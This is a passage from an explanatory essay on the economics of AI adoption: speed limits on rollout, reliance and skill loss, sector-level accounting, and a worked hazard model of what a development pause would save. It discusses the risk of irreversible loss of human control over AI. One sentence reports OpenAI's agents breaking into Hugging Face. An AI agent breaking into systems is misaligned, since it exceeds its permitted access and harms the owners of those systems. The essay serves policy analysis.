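Gans's result also depends on harm showing up quickly. If a harm takes twenty years to appear, rapid adoption can make a society dependent long before the evidence arrives.

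### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting, and that can never reduce the technology's scale. Some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed, whatever the scale.

They propose a limit on how far the company may expand in each period. The limit is similar to a daily irreversibility budget, except that the regulator revises its size as evidence comes in. The company pays nothing for expanding up to the limit and may not go beyond it.

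The regulator sets the limit at the scale it would choose itself, given what it knows. The company may know more and is more willing than society to take risks. If the company still chooses to expand more slowly, it probably has a good reason, so the regulator should let it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case result across the companies their model allows. They leave open where the limit should be and how to enforce it.

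### Reliance that builds up gradually

A speed limit works on a technology whose scale someone can measure, but reliance is harder to measure because it consists partly of things people stop doing. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) models changes in skills, the workforce and the distribution of wealth as lasting effects of adoption. A decision that is beneficial at first can therefore leave people with worse choices later.

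*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems can collapse if they use AI too much. Each user values that ability less than society does, so people use more AI than is best overall. Moderate use can still benefit everyone, since some of the effort it saves was redundant. Because the model is theoretical, it can't be used to predict the level of use at which the collapse would begin.

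A threshold like this makes it hard to charge for individual decisions. Suppose a region has ten hospitals with ten radiologists each, and its training programme will close if fewer than 30 radiologists remain. The programme will survive if seven hospitals replace their radiologists with software, but not if an eighth does. If each hospital were charged for its own effect, the first seven would pay nothing and the eighth would pay for the entire loss. The health authority could more simply let at most seven hospitals switch, much as a safe minimum standard protects a species, but it would have to know that the threshold is 30.

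A society could also pay to preserve its ability to stop relying on AI. If keeping enough radiologists in practice costs $2 million a year and rebuilding the profession would cost $200 million, the annual payment is worthwhile when the chance of needing them in a given year is above 1%.

Reliance can also give power to whoever supplies the AI. If one company's software runs a country's tax system, the company can make leaving more expensive, for instance by storing the records in a format that only its software can read. The cost of reversal then depends partly on a company that profits from keeping it high, and the tax authority may have to ask that same company to estimate the cost.

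Gans also worries that by the time a harm appears, one design of a technology may be so far ahead that switching to a safer one is impractical. He cites nuclear power, where military needs influenced which designs countries adopted, and suggests funding several kinds of AI research at once. He also points to social media, which many people worry harms children's mental health, but which is now so widespread that regulators have no simple solution.

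### Who would keep the account?

A developer knows its own model best, but it bears little of the harm from releasing it and can't see the total harm from all developers' releases. A national regulator could track that total for developers in its own country, but people there could still download models from abroad.

For reliance, the best candidates to keep the account are probably bodies that already oversee a whole sector, such as a health ministry. They would have to keep it for decades, so the discount rate would matter a great deal. A reversal that costs $1 billion in 50 years counts as about $141 million today at a rate of 4%, but $372 million at 2%. Most ministers would also leave office long before anyone knew whether their estimates were right.

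The figures in Acemoglu and Lensman's example are a poor basis for such an account. They took growth rates from published forecasts and doubled a 10% figure from a survey of AI experts to get the 20% chance of disaster. But they assumed that half the sectors would be unable to switch back. If that share were 10%, the sector that should wait about 29 years would wait only about 12. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain such values are and call for careful empirical work.

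A hospital could collect some of the missing data by having its staff work without AI for a week every year. It would learn how much slower they had become and which tasks they could no longer do. The exercise would also help them keep their skills.

### What a pause saves and what it spends

The best-known proposal for keeping society's options open is to pause AI development. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Current proposals are more gradual. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that slowing down could give safety research another year or two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested limiting each company to a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month.

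Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the group's figures to examine what a pause would achieve. They put the chance of an irreversible loss of human control at 75% if companies go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at full speed, which takes 18 months. (Surveys of AI researchers give much lower median risks, of 5% to 10%.)

His formula uses a cumulative hazard *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*H*). At full speed, *H* is 1.386, which gives 75%. During a 12-month pause at the start, safety research reduces all later hazard to 35.6% of what it would have been. The models already in use add a hazard of 0.018 while everyone waits. The total is

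$$0.356 \times 1.386 + 0.018 \approx 0.511,$$

or a 40% chance of catastrophe. This is not evidence that a pause would work that well, because Li Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce the 40%, which was another of the group's judgements. If the research were half as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75%, the same formula would give 57%. If it achieved nothing, the risk would be about 76%, slightly higher than with no pause.

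A pause also uses up an option. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers stopped. A country that uses that year now can't use it later, when its models are more dangerous and it knows more about them. In Li Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

By that stage, however, the models already in use are dangerous themselves, which weakens the case for saving the pause until then. Just before the end, they account for half the hazard, or about 0.6 a month. If development stopped there and nothing else changed, the chance of catastrophe within a month would still be about 45%. Early research also protects every later model.

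Customers also lose from the delay. Li Gan considers a developer that puts all its computing power into safety research for a year and then resumes development at the original pace. In one version, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and all of it in the first two. The catastrophe risk falls to 8% if safety research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. He also assumes that the developer obeys the rules, and he represents the rival only as a deadline.

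Gans opposes a pause because people would learn too little about harms that appear only in use. Koh and Sanguanmoo support limits on speed in principle, but wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 letter calling for a pause seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But people learned about that kind of failure because companies had kept building more capable agents, so a pause in 2023 would have delayed that knowledge as well as the break-in.
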